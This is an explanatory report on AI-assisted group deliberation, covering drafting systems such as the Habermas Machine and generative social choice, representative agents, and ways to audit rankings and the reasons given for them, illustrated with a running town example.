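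BARD uses a *Delphi* process, in which people first answer alone, then see one another's work under pseudonyms and revise their own. A facilitator puts together the group's version. The process protects against loud members better than open discussion does, but it gives the facilitator the final say on what goes in.

In one experiment, groups of up to eight used the software to work on three problems over five weeks. Independent raters scored their reports higher than those of people who worked alone with other tools, so the advantage may come partly from having more people. A smaller experiment compared 29 people who used the software alone with 30 who used ordinary office programs and had some general training in reasoning. The software helped there too, which suggests that group size doesn't explain all of the benefit.

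Taking part requires a lot of effort. The full training takes about four hours, and only 145 of the 198 people who started in the BARD groups took part in all five weeks. The network also covers only what is likely to happen, so people still have to decide how much they value a safer journey or a cheaper parking space. A town could reasonably ask eight volunteers to build a network for a single disputed fact, such as whether late buses would reduce attacks, and publish it before everyone else votes.

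## Group statements written by AI

Every method described so far ranks suggestions that residents wrote, even if software has merged or relabelled them. A language model can also draft new statements for the group to rank. Sometimes a second model ranks the drafts beforehand by predicting what each member would think of them.

The main argument for drafting is that the best option may be one nobody proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum as a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not pick anything in between, even if more of them would have supported it.

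The town has a similar gap, since nobody approves both the car-free street and cheaper parking. A model might draft "Close the high street to cars during shopping hours and make the car park behind it cheaper." If all 62 supporters of the car-free street and 20 of the 32 parking supporters accepted this, the draft would have 82 approvals, more than any original proposal. The town would have to ask people whether they would accept it.

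### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested in the UK. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like this:

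1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The paragraphs averaged 65 words, and most gave a reason as well as a position.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze rule, which compares chains of majorities, and shows the leading statements to the group. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote under this rule.
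5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. Each member then privately writes a critique of it.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the light of the critiques. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A full round takes about 15 minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team removed parts of the system one at a time, the predicted vote in steps 3 and 4 proved to contribute most to producing statements that people strongly endorsed.

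### The British experiments

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Neither side revised its statement after critiques, so the test doesn't show how the mediators would do with a second draft.

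The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, although the article's summary mentions higher ratings for perceived fairness.

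In three rounds of testing, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people liked the revisions simply because they had worked for them, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements ignored them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

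After a session with the machine, the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed also grew, by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that the mediation had an effect beyond exposure to other views.

The team repeated the experiment with a demographically representative sample of 200 people in a three-week online citizens' assembly. Endorsement was about as high, and groups again moved closer together. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that groups tended to move in the same direction. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

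Shifts like these would be worrying if the model had pushed people toward them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of a group's statements and the direction its members' views moved (p = 0.15). This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small push, which could add up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange views through a biased AI system and describes how the bias can grow as they keep talking.

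### Do minority views survive?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine favours majorities. They used embeddings to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the statement gave each side. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave them a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36. Participants still moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

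This is good evidence that the statements did not ignore the minority's position. It is only weak evidence that they included the minority's reasons, because the line only records which side a text is on. A statement could lean the right amount towards people who oppose votes at 16 and still leave out their reasons.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that ordinary summaries by 18 AI models tended to under-represent both people who felt they were in the minority and opinions with unusual content. For unusual content, the average gap in representation was 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen opinions.

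The same study found that summary quality rose as the number of opinions summarized grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers see this as a limit on how far summaries can scale, but it also means that summaries of 300 opinions were, on average, no worse than summaries of about 100. They found no meaningful effect from the order in which the model read the opinions, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites the study as showing one.

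These results don't transfer directly to the Habermas Machine, because the models in that study wrote a summary in one go, without predicting how each person would react to it. But Tessler and colleagues tested no groups larger than five, where a minority is one or two people and hard to overlook. They argue that the method could in theory work for hundreds of people, though a point made by three people in 300 would be much easier to overlook.

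### Replications and critics

The 200-person assembly is the team's own replication, and its results matched the earlier ones. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Participants saw no actual AI output, so they might feel differently after using a system that works well.

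Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's point that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Another criticism, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, is that the machine turns deliberation into a search for agreeable statements. On this view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and people who never talk to each other miss that understanding.

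Tessler and colleagues say a group statement can describe a range of views. They also admit that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, not because it fully matches their own view. That is a reasonable defence of the machine as a mediator, but a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the endorsements as a count of support.

### Several statements instead of one

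A single statement has to satisfy everyone at once. *Generative social choice*, the approach of Fish and colleagues, produces a short list in which different statements can speak for different people and may contradict each other. It asks a language model to do two things:

- Given one person's text, predict how well any statement would represent that person.
- Given a set of people and a number *r*, write the statement that makes the *r*-th most satisfied person in the set as satisfied as possible.

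Suppose the town wants five statements, each representing 20 of its 100 residents. The model first writes the statement that maximises the satisfaction of the 20th most satisfied resident. The software predicts how each resident would rate it, assigns it to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings, and sets those residents aside. The model and software repeat these steps with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement.

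Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list satisfies balanced justified representation (explained in the section on proportional coverage), applied here to levels of satisfaction instead of simple approvals. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just the ones that people submitted. This makes it much stronger than any guarantee possible with Polis or Remesh, which choose only among participants' own statements.

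The proof assumes that the model carries out both tasks perfectly, which no model does. The second task also requires the model to read the text of everyone in the set, which may be the whole town. Fish and colleagues prove that no practical method can avoid such long inputs without assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. With suitable assumptions, the model only needs to read the text of random samples of people.

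The researchers tested the process on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents wrote their views, and the system produced five statements from them. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched each statement to 20 of them. In this second group, 84 people thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is impressive for a divisive topic, especially since the second group had not written any of the opinions behind the statements.

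*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for errors in the model's predicted ratings and for drafted statements that have fewer supporters than the best possible ones. As these errors grow, the guarantee weakens gradually, so a group has to be larger or more dissatisfied before the rule protects it. The process can run without anyone knowing how large the model's errors are, but the organiser has to know this to tell how much protection people have.

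They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If the town allows 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 residents to support it. This stops a list from giving a small group too much space. When nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one sentence for each would make the group look evenly divided. Under the balanced rule, nine tenths of the words go to the majority opinion.

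Boehmer and colleagues built a working version with the model GPT-4o and ran it on four datasets, drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving a city. It beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. The satisfaction scores were a model's predictions, though, because nobody could ask the people who had written the texts. Drafting statements this way also takes many model calls, as *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes.

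A list preserves reasons better than a single statement does. With five places, each statement stands for exactly 20 residents, so the 36 who want night buses for safety and the 24 who want them for late shifts are both large enough groups to deserve one. If residents care which reason a statement gives, the list should contain both. With two places, neither group would be large enough. Even the five-place list wouldn't show that 36 people hold the first reason and 24 the second, because each statement stands for the same number of people.

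### Agents that speak for people

AI mediators save the organiser time, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) gives this as a reason to let an AI agent deliberate on each person's behalf. The agent learns the person's views and then argues for them in a discussion with other agents.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test of this idea. In a preregistered study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities in AI safety. In one, they joined a text discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own. On a ten-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the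 agent and 6.1 for the single model.

Anthis and colleagues say that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The first figure depends on how they measured satisfaction:

| Measure | Agent's lead over single model | Direct participation's lead over single model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
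| Side-by-side rating of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standard deviations. People thought the agents were nearly as fair as taking part themselves, and the difference was not significant, but they liked the agents noticeably less. Some felt they had lost control, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

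Each discussion had one human and four AI personas, so the study can't show how people would react if their agents met the agents of real neighbours, or whether the result would represent a real group.

The same team ran 5,947 simulated discussions to see what gives an agent influence. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if the person told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. In the town, a resident who knew these tricks, or paid for a better model, would have more influence than a neighbour who didn't. People also have a reason to use the tricks, because participants with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented by an agent.

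When agents had to write open-ended policy proposals, all 1,000 simulated discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The personas were satisfied too easily, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points to the same weakness in a different setting. An organiser who used agents to draft proposals might therefore report an agreement that residents would not have reached.

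### A reason that nobody holds in full

A fluent group statement usually includes a justification, and the voting rule helps decide which one. Suppose five residents support night buses, three from X because they want a safe way home and two from Y because they want to reach late shifts. The model drafts three statements, one mentioning only safety, one only late shifts, and one both. If everyone ranks the statement with only their own reason first and the combined statement second, the safety statement beats each rival by three to two, and the Schulze rule picks it. The two residents from Y may still endorse it because they want the buses, even though it leaves out their reason.

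If one of the three from X prefers the combined statement, the combined statement wins instead, again by three to two against each rival. All five might happily sign it. A reader would assume that all five want the buses for both reasons, when none of them does. If the safety argument failed, the statement would still seem to have a second reason behind it, but three of its five supporters would have lost their only reason.

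As a group grows, a statement of fixed length can hold a smaller share of what people wrote. If 100 residents each write 65 words, they produce 6,500 words, and a 126-word statement has room for about 2% of them. The model has to choose which reasons to mention, and people then approve the text as a whole rather than each reason in it.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure that can detect agreement without shared reasoning. People rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, the measure compares how similar their considerations are with how similar their rankings are:

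score = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two similarities)

Both similarities are correlations. Suppose two residents rank the town's proposals almost identically (0.9) but share few considerations (0.2). The two similarities differ by 0.7, so the pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. Two residents who disagree about both, at −0.6 and −0.7, score 0.8. The measure gives a high score to a group whose members understand why they disagree, and a low score to one that has agreed on night buses for unrelated reasons.

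Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' arguments were about as respectful and well justified as people's, but their scores on this measure rose only slightly, mostly on practical questions rather than ethical ones. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of views in human assemblies. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning but shouldn't replace it, and argues that the Habermas Machine and generative social choice both assume too much.

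The evidence against letting agents deliberate alone is strong, but it is weaker against the other two systems, where people write the opinions and the model only drafts from them. Applying Flechtner's measure to a group before and after it used the Habermas Machine would be a fairer test, and would show whether the eight-point rise in agreement came with any shared reasons.

Until someone does that, the town could let the model draft proposals but not justifications. The model might draft "Run buses until two in the morning", and residents would vote on that sentence. Below it, the town would print the reasons people had given in their own words, with the number who relied on each.

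## Checking the ranking and the reasons given for it

If the town prints "36 residents want night buses for a safe way home", readers can't check the figure unless they can see how the town got it. An *audit* is a check that someone other than the organiser can do using the published data and rule. A ranking can pass one audit and fail another. For example, the sums may be right but the lead too small to mean much, or the order may be reliable even though few supporters hold the reasons printed beside it.

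### Can an outsider get the same result?

The simplest audit is to repeat the calculation. An outsider who has the town's approval matrix and its rule should get 62, 60, 46 and 32. If they don't, the organiser has made a mistake, changed the data or used a different rule. The matrix contains private views, so the town could publish it with random codes in place of names and tell each resident only their own code. Residents can then check their own rows, and anyone can check the calculation. Someone who knows a neighbour's two favourites and main reason may still recognise that neighbour's row.

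Sorting the messages is harder to repeat, because a language model may label the same message differently on a second run. The town should publish the final labels so that outsiders can at least start from those. Syed and colleagues would let a model label an argument only when its author submits it, so that the author can see and dispute the label before anyone else reads the argument.

Random choices should be recorded too. If software randomly picks which proposals each resident sees, the town can publish the seed, the starting number that determines the draw. It could take the seed from a public lottery held after submissions close, so that nobody can accuse it of trying several seeds and keeping the most convenient one.

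A correct count still leaves out what people read before they voted. When residents submit more arguments than anyone will read, software decides which ones each voter sees, and organisers rarely publish how. Syed and colleagues propose seven criteria for such software, each with a test:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Run the rule twice on the same data and get the same list |
| Evidence locality | Change an argument outside a stated neighbourhood and see no change in the score |
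| Author blindness | Swap the authors' names and get the same ranking |
| Semantic abstinence | Replace every text with a code and get the same list |
| Reproducibility | Rebuild from the archive any list that a voter saw |
| Contestability | Break a score into parts and trace each part to a public record |
| Configurability | Give two voters different settings and check that each gets the right list for their settings |

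They treat these criteria as requirements that can't be traded for accuracy. Nobody defends the secret ballot by claiming that it measures preferences more precisely, and they think a public rule doesn't need that defence either. A ranking system that learns from users' behaviour fails at least four of the criteria, however good its choices are.

Their own rule meets all seven with a short formula:

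score = endorsements + α × (endorsements of the arguments it supports) + β × (endorsements of the arguments it rebuts)

An endorsement is a vote that cites the argument. In the worked example, the argument that late-night buses reduce drink-driving crashes has 31 endorsements, and it rebuts an objection about depot noise that has 9. With β set at 0.5, it scores 31 + 0.5 × 9 = 35.5. An argument gets credit for the arguments it links to but not for those that link to it, so campaigners can't raise its score by posting dozens of arguments that link to it.

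I expect organisers to argue about semantic abstinence, the criterion that a rule should ignore what arguments mean. This prevents the rule from favouring one side's content, but also from detecting that 50 arguments make the same point.

### Flooding and fake accounts

Syed and colleagues tested their rule in about 17,000 simulated runs. In the standard set-up, 1,000 simulated voters arrive one after another at a poll on, for example, basic income. Each side has 30 possible reasons, and each voter sees up to 20 arguments per side. Then half vote and cite an argument they saw, 40% vote without citing one, and 10% write their own.

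Voters saw on average 81% of the reasons collected by the end of the poll. A selector with access to the arguments' labels would have shown them 84%. The gap is 0.031 in the detailed results and 0.035 in the abstract, so using a public rule reduces the share of reasons shown very little. Most of the missing reasons had not yet been collected when the voter arrived, and voters saw 97% of those that had. A town could avoid much of this loss by collecting reasons before opening the vote.

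A random selection of arguments did almost as well as the rule, scoring 0.818 against 0.821. The rule did better when many arguments gave no valid reason for their side. When 70% of the new arguments were like this, the rule covered up to 58% of the reasons and random selection covered 51%.

In the flooding attack, a quarter of the voters form a coalition. Each member writes a new argument giving the same two reasons and links it to the most popular arguments. According to the abstract, coverage falls from 0.81 to 0.34 if every link counts in full, and to 0.44 if a link's weight depends on the share of voters on that side who made it. The detailed results for a coalition of this size are worse, at about 0.22 and 0.37. A random selection kept 0.44, so the rule did worse than chance on this measure, because it uses the endorsement counts that the coalition inflates. The rule was still better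 for readers who stop early, since its first five arguments covered 32% of the reasons, against 19% for the random list.

Repetition caused most of the drop in coverage. A coalition that wrote just as much but varied its reasons lowered coverage only to 0.75. Closer coordination weakened the attack. When groups of 50 members all backed the same argument and the same links, coverage recovered to 0.76, because the coalition had fewer separate arguments to fill the list with.

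Average coverage also does not show all of the harm. With a coalition of 15%, average coverage was 0.52, but 58% of voters saw less than half of the reasons on one of the two sides. An auditor should therefore report each voter's coverage on the side where it was lower.

These runs show how the rule performs if voters behave as the programmers assumed. The simulated voters never change their minds, get bored or find an argument moving. The simulator also matches voters to arguments in a way that makes them endorse empty arguments less often than good ones. If real people endorsed empty slogans as readily as good arguments, the rule's advantage over a random list would disappear. Syed and colleagues didn't examine whether the rule puts minority views at a disadvantage. I suspect it does, because a reason that few people hold collects few endorsements.

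The simulation also assumes that every account belongs to a real, eligible person who votes once. If a coalition can add endorsements by creating fake accounts, none of the results hold. In the town, the car-free street leads by two, so the order is wrong if three of its 62 supporters are fake. Some rules are more vulnerable to fake accounts than a simple count is. In the earlier Polis example, five accounts that formed their own group cut a statement's consensus score by 86%. Justified representation would guarantee 25 fake accounts a place on a list of five, since they would make up a fifth of the 125 participants.

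Identical ballots are poor evidence of fraud. The town's 100 honest residents cast only six different ballots, and 30 of them cast the same one. Verifying accounts, for instance with a letter to each address, is a better check. The town can then rank the proposals with and without the unconfirmed accounts. If the two rankings differ, the town should say so before it announces a winner.

### Would the order survive a different hundred residents?

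Suppose the 100 residents are a sample from a much larger town. Another 100 would have voted slightly differently, and a lead of 62 to 60 might have disappeared. *Resampling*, which statisticians call the bootstrap, estimates how much the result depends on who took part. The auditor draws one of the 100 rows at random, records it, puts it back, and repeats this until there are 100 rows, so some residents appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then counts the approvals and repeats the whole process, usually several thousand times.

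Each draw must take a whole resident, with all of their approvals, because drawing approvals individually would break the link between one person's approvals. It would also give too much weight to someone who had posted twelve messages, if the data still contained all twelve.

Of the 100 residents, 32 approve the car-free street but not night buses, 30 approve night buses but not the street, and 38 approve both or neither. Only the first 62 can affect which of the two leads. The table shows how often resampling reverses the order of some pairs:

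| Pair, in original order | Lead | Order reverses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free street, night buses | 2 | 38% | 5% |
| Night buses, pavements | 14 | 7% | 1% |
| Pavements, cheaper parking | 14 | 3% | 1% |
| Car-free street, pavements | 16 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Night buses overtake the car-free street in almost four out of ten resamples, so the town would do better to report a joint first place, with both totals, than a single winner. If the whole town were divided in the same proportions, the town would need to ask about 4,200 people to reduce reversals to 5%.

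The gap of 14 between night buses and pavements is less certain than the gap of 14 between pavements and parking. Nearly all the residents (94) approve only one of night buses and pavements, so a different sample could change that gap a lot. Only 62 approve just one of pavements and parking, so that gap would tend to change less.

The organiser should decide what counts as a tie before seeing the votes. If two options tie when more than 10% of resamples reverse their order, the car-free street and night buses share first place, followed by pavements, then parking. If the threshold is 5%, night buses tie with both the car-free street and pavements, but the car-free street still clearly beats pavements. A ranked list can't show this, which is a good reason to publish the percentages as well.

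The same method works for other rules. The cycle of majorities in the town's full rankings appears in only about 60% of resamples. In the others, at least one of the two narrow majorities, 54 to 46 and 55 to 45, becomes a tie or a defeat. The cycle may therefore be partly due to chance.

Resampling can also test the ranking of reasons. Among supporters of night buses, 36 cite safety and 24 cite late shifts, and late shifts come out ahead in about 5% of resamples.

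Resampling measures only chance variation in who took part. If the town has just 100 residents and all of them voted, 62 to 60 is the result. If retired homeowners were twice as likely as shift workers to answer, every resample will have the same bias. Resampling also doesn't catch labelling errors, because it copies each wrong label along with the resident. To check the labels, the town can have a second person or model label the messages and then recount. For rules with adjustable settings, such as the number of groups in Polis, it can try several reasonable values and see whether the top of the list changes.

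### Who is left out?

A short list whose first place is beyond dispute can still contain nothing that a third of the town supports. With approval votes, this kind of failure is easy to check for. A list of *k* proposals for *n* people fails justified representation if at least *n*/*k* people who approve nothing on the list all approve the same proposal off it.

All six possible pairs of the town's proposals pass, so a score is more useful than a pass-or-fail result. The score is the size of the largest such group divided by *n*/*k*, which is 50 here. Lower is better, and a list fails when its score reaches 1.

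| Two-item list | Residents with nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Night buses, pavements | 0 | 0 |
| Car-free street, cheaper parking | 6 | 0.12 |
| Car-free street, night buses | 8 | 0.16 |
| Car-free street, pavements | 24 | 0.48 |
| Pavements, cheaper parking | 30 | 0.60 |
| Night buses, cheaper parking | 32 | 0.64 |

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, ran this kind of audit on real deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then questions a panel of experts. There is never time for every question, so a moderator chooses which ones to ask. The data came from 12 sessions on American democratic reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Participants proposed 48 to 293 questions per session, and there was room for 7 to 11.

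Participants had not voted on one another's questions, so De and colleagues estimated each person's preferences by using embeddings to measure how similar each question was to the one that person had proposed. For each unasked question and each possible level of similarity, the audit counts the people for whom that question is above the level but no question on the list is. The largest count determines the score. The fastest version of the algorithm sorts people by similarity first, so it is fast enough to run on many alternative lists.

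The moderators' lists failed in six of the 12 sessions. In the session with the worst score, 2.23, a group of 27 people was large enough to earn a place on the list, yet about 60 people would have been better served by the same unasked question than by any question that was asked. In three sessions the moderator's list did worse than the average random list. This is a poor result for a method that organisers regard as careful, although moderators may also have been choosing questions for clarity or for what the experts could answer.

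An optimisation program that searched the participants' own questions for the best list scored between 0.24 and 0.53. GPT-4o, which wrote new questions to summarise the old ones, was less reliable. De and colleagues generated 100 lists per session with it, and the average list failed in three of the 12 sessions and did worse than the moderator in two. The best of the 100 did much better, beating the optimised list in three sessions, tying in three and losing in six. So an organiser who lets a model draft a list should ask for many drafts and audit them all, which takes little extra effort.

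The weak point is the estimate of what people wanted. De and colleagues tested the embeddings on pairs of questions from the website Quora and found they recognised duplicates well, but they couldn't ask the original participants what they wanted. Similar wording doesn't always mean similar wishes. "How soon can we close the high street to cars?" and "How can we stop the closure of the high street to cars?" would probably have similar embeddings. A town that has real approvals should use those instead of estimates.

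The audit also accounts only for proposals that someone made. If 30 residents wanted a playground but nobody suggested one, the score wouldn't change. Nor does the audit cover people who never took part, so the town should compare its participants with census figures for age, district and working hours.

An organiser can apply the same test to reasons. If the town has room to print five reasons for the whole consultation, any reason that at least 20 residents rely on should appear, unless those residents already see another of their reasons on the page. "Safe way home", with 36 people, and "late shifts", with 24, both qualify.

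### Are these really people's reasons?

Every printed reason should be traceable to the messages it came from, and every message to one person. An auditor can pick reasons at random and read the quotations behind them. A reason fails this check if the quotations don't make the point, if they argue for a different proposal, or if the messages came from far fewer people than their number suggests, such as 36 messages from nine people.

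A quotation shows only that someone gave the reason. To find out whether they relied on it, the town has to ask them, and with 36 people it can ask them all. With 10,000 supporters, it could ask a random 200. If 150 confirm that they relied on the reason, the share among all supporters is probably within six percentage points of 75%, assuming that those who reply resemble those who don't. The town should then report that about 7,500 people relied on the reason, instead of 10,000.

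People may also confirm a reason out of politeness or because it sounds plausible. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. In some trials they secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. An auditor can allow for this by mixing in a reason that the resident never gave. If 70% of residents confirm their real reason and 60% confirm the invented one, the confirmations are very weak evidence that the reasons were recorded correctly.

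The stronger test is to remove the reason and see whether support changes. In its earlier recount, the town assumed that all 36 people who relied on safety would stop approving the buses. Asking them whether they would is better, but people aren't very good at predicting their own reactions. If the town really has new police figures about attacks at bus stops, it can run a small experiment. It can show the figures to a random 18 of the 36, ask all 36 again whether they approve the buses, and then show the figures to everyone.

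Suppose 17 of the 18 who haven't seen the figures still approve, against six of the 18 who have. Then the approval of about 61% of this group, or 22 people, depended on the safety argument, and support for the buses would fall from 60 to about 38 without it. With groups this small, the true loss could be anywhere from about 13 to 31 people, which would leave the buses anywhere from second place to last. The test is much more informative with several hundred people. It also needs a control, such as an equally discouraging fact about something the supporters don't care about. If that lowers support just as much, people are reacting to bad news in general.

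None of this justifies inventing figures. If the town has no real evidence against a reason, it can ask a hypothetical question instead and accept that the answer will be weaker evidence.

An organiser who uses software to explain a ranking should also run a version of this test on the software, by deleting every mention of safety from the messages, running the system again, and checking whether night buses keep their place. If they do, the software was wrong to say that safety put them there. The two tests can give different results. The town's count of approvals ignores reasons, so deleting the mentions of safety would not change the ranking, but the buses might lose most of their support if people were told that the safety argument is false.

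### The Deliberative Reason Index

These tests check one reason at a time. The *Deliberative Reason Index*, which Flechtner applied to groups of AI agents, instead measures whether a group's reasons and choices fit together as a whole. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) used it on 19 forums of people.

Participants first say how far they agree with about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, which the researchers call considerations. They then rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten. They do both in private, before and after the discussion. One of the forums was a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, about a road through the Daintree rainforest. Its considerations included claims about coral reefs, tourism and access to remote areas, and its options ranged from closing the road to paving it.

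For every pair of participants, the researchers compare the correlation between the pair's views of the considerations (*c*) with the correlation between the pair's rankings (*p*). In the version Flechtner used, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between *c* and *p*.

As *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains, researchers usually plot each pair as a point, with *c* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical axis. A pair on the diagonal agrees exactly as much about the options as about the considerations. The closer the points are to this line, the higher the index.

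Three residents show why this isn't a measure of agreement:

| Pair | *c*, before and after | *p*, before | *p*, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Before the discussion, Cara ranks the proposals much as the others do, although she shares few of their views. The gaps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the index is 0.4. During the discussion she realises that her concerns favour different proposals, and she changes her ranking. Every gap is now 0.1 and the index is 0.8. The group agrees less on the ranking than before, but the differences in ranking now reflect differences in views.

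The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In the Queensland jury, which had 12 members (66 pairs), the index went from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that political campaigning had divided people who agreed about a lot, and that the discussion let them act on that agreement. Across all the forums, taking part raised the index by about 0.11 on average, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, but a control group that only answered the surveys did not.

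How organisers began a forum mattered most. Forums improved more when participants first spent time building a group, for instance by working out their own principles for the discussion. This helped particularly with complicated issues. Extra days made no clear difference. A town that wants considered reasons might therefore gain more from an hour spent on ground rules than from another evening of debate.

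These results call for some caution because only 387 of the 722 participants completed the surveys, and all the forums were in Western countries. Giving people information can raise the index by itself, and Niemeyer and colleagues found it difficult to separate this from the effect of discussion. They also concede that the index would rise if people conformed on both the considerations and the options. They reasonably reply to the charge of simple conformity that participants answered in private, and that pairs who continued to disagree also moved closer to the line.

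The index can't detect rationalisation. If Cara had kept her ranking and adjusted her stated views to fit it, the gaps would have closed in the same way. The index also depends on which statements the organiser chose. If none of them mentions late shifts, it can't show that some people want the buses so they can get to work. Scores from surveys that use different statements therefore aren't strictly comparable.

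A high score can also come from a group that was never very diverse. Flechtner therefore also measures diversity, as the average distance between participants' survey answers. Discussion normally brings people's answers closer together, but the AI agents' answers moved further apart. An organiser should publish the diversity figure beside the index.

Flechtner says the index runs from −1 to 1, but under the formula a pair who agree completely on the considerations and rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2 and score −3. Niemeyer and colleagues measure the distance at right angles to the diagonal, which makes each gap smaller by a factor of about 1.4, so it is safest to compare scores only when the same code produced them.

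The town has four proposals, and the correlation between two rankings of four items can take only 11 values, so the index would be coarse. The index checks the quality of a discussion, so even a precise score wouldn't show which reason to worry about. The town would still need to trace reasons to find out what happens if the safety argument fails.

### Deriving a result from principles

An outsider may accept that the sums are right and still ask why this result should count as the group's choice. Researchers in voting theory have developed a way to answer that with a short proof. For the town's approval count, a proof that the car-free street ranks above night buses could go like this:

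1. Every resident counts equally, so names don't matter.
2. A resident who approves both proposals, or neither, has no effect on their order. That sets aside 38 people.
3. A resident who approves only the car-free street and one who approves only night buses cancel each other out. That sets aside 30 pairs.
4. If everyone who is left approves the car-free street and not night buses, the street ranks higher. Two such residents are left.

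Anyone can check these steps by hand, and a person who dislikes the result has to say which principle they reject.

In 2020 Arthur Boixel and Ulle Endriss described a method for finding such arguments by computer. It takes the ballots, the outcome and a list of principles, and searches for particular applications of the principles that together rule out every other outcome. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes how the approach developed. People had to turn the first version's output into a readable argument, but a later version by Boixel and co-authors produces structured steps automatically.

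These proofs could in theory become too long to read. Dominik Peters and co-authors showed in 2020 that for the Borda rule the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of options, however many people vote. This suggests that a proof for four proposals should be short enough to read, but one for 269 may not be.

A justification of this kind explains why the votes lead to the result under the chosen principles, not why people voted as they did. The four steps above would be the same whether every supporter of the car-free street wanted cleaner air, half of them wanted more café tables, or all of them had misread the question. If the supporters' reason turned out to be wrong, the proof would still be valid for the old ballots, but it would not show what residents now want.

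It also doesn't show that the result is the only reasonable one. Approval counting, Borda and Kemeny each put a different proposal first in the town, and theorists can defend all three rules with good principles. An organiser who picks the principles after the count can find a respectable justification for any of the three winners, so the town should publish its principles before anyone votes.

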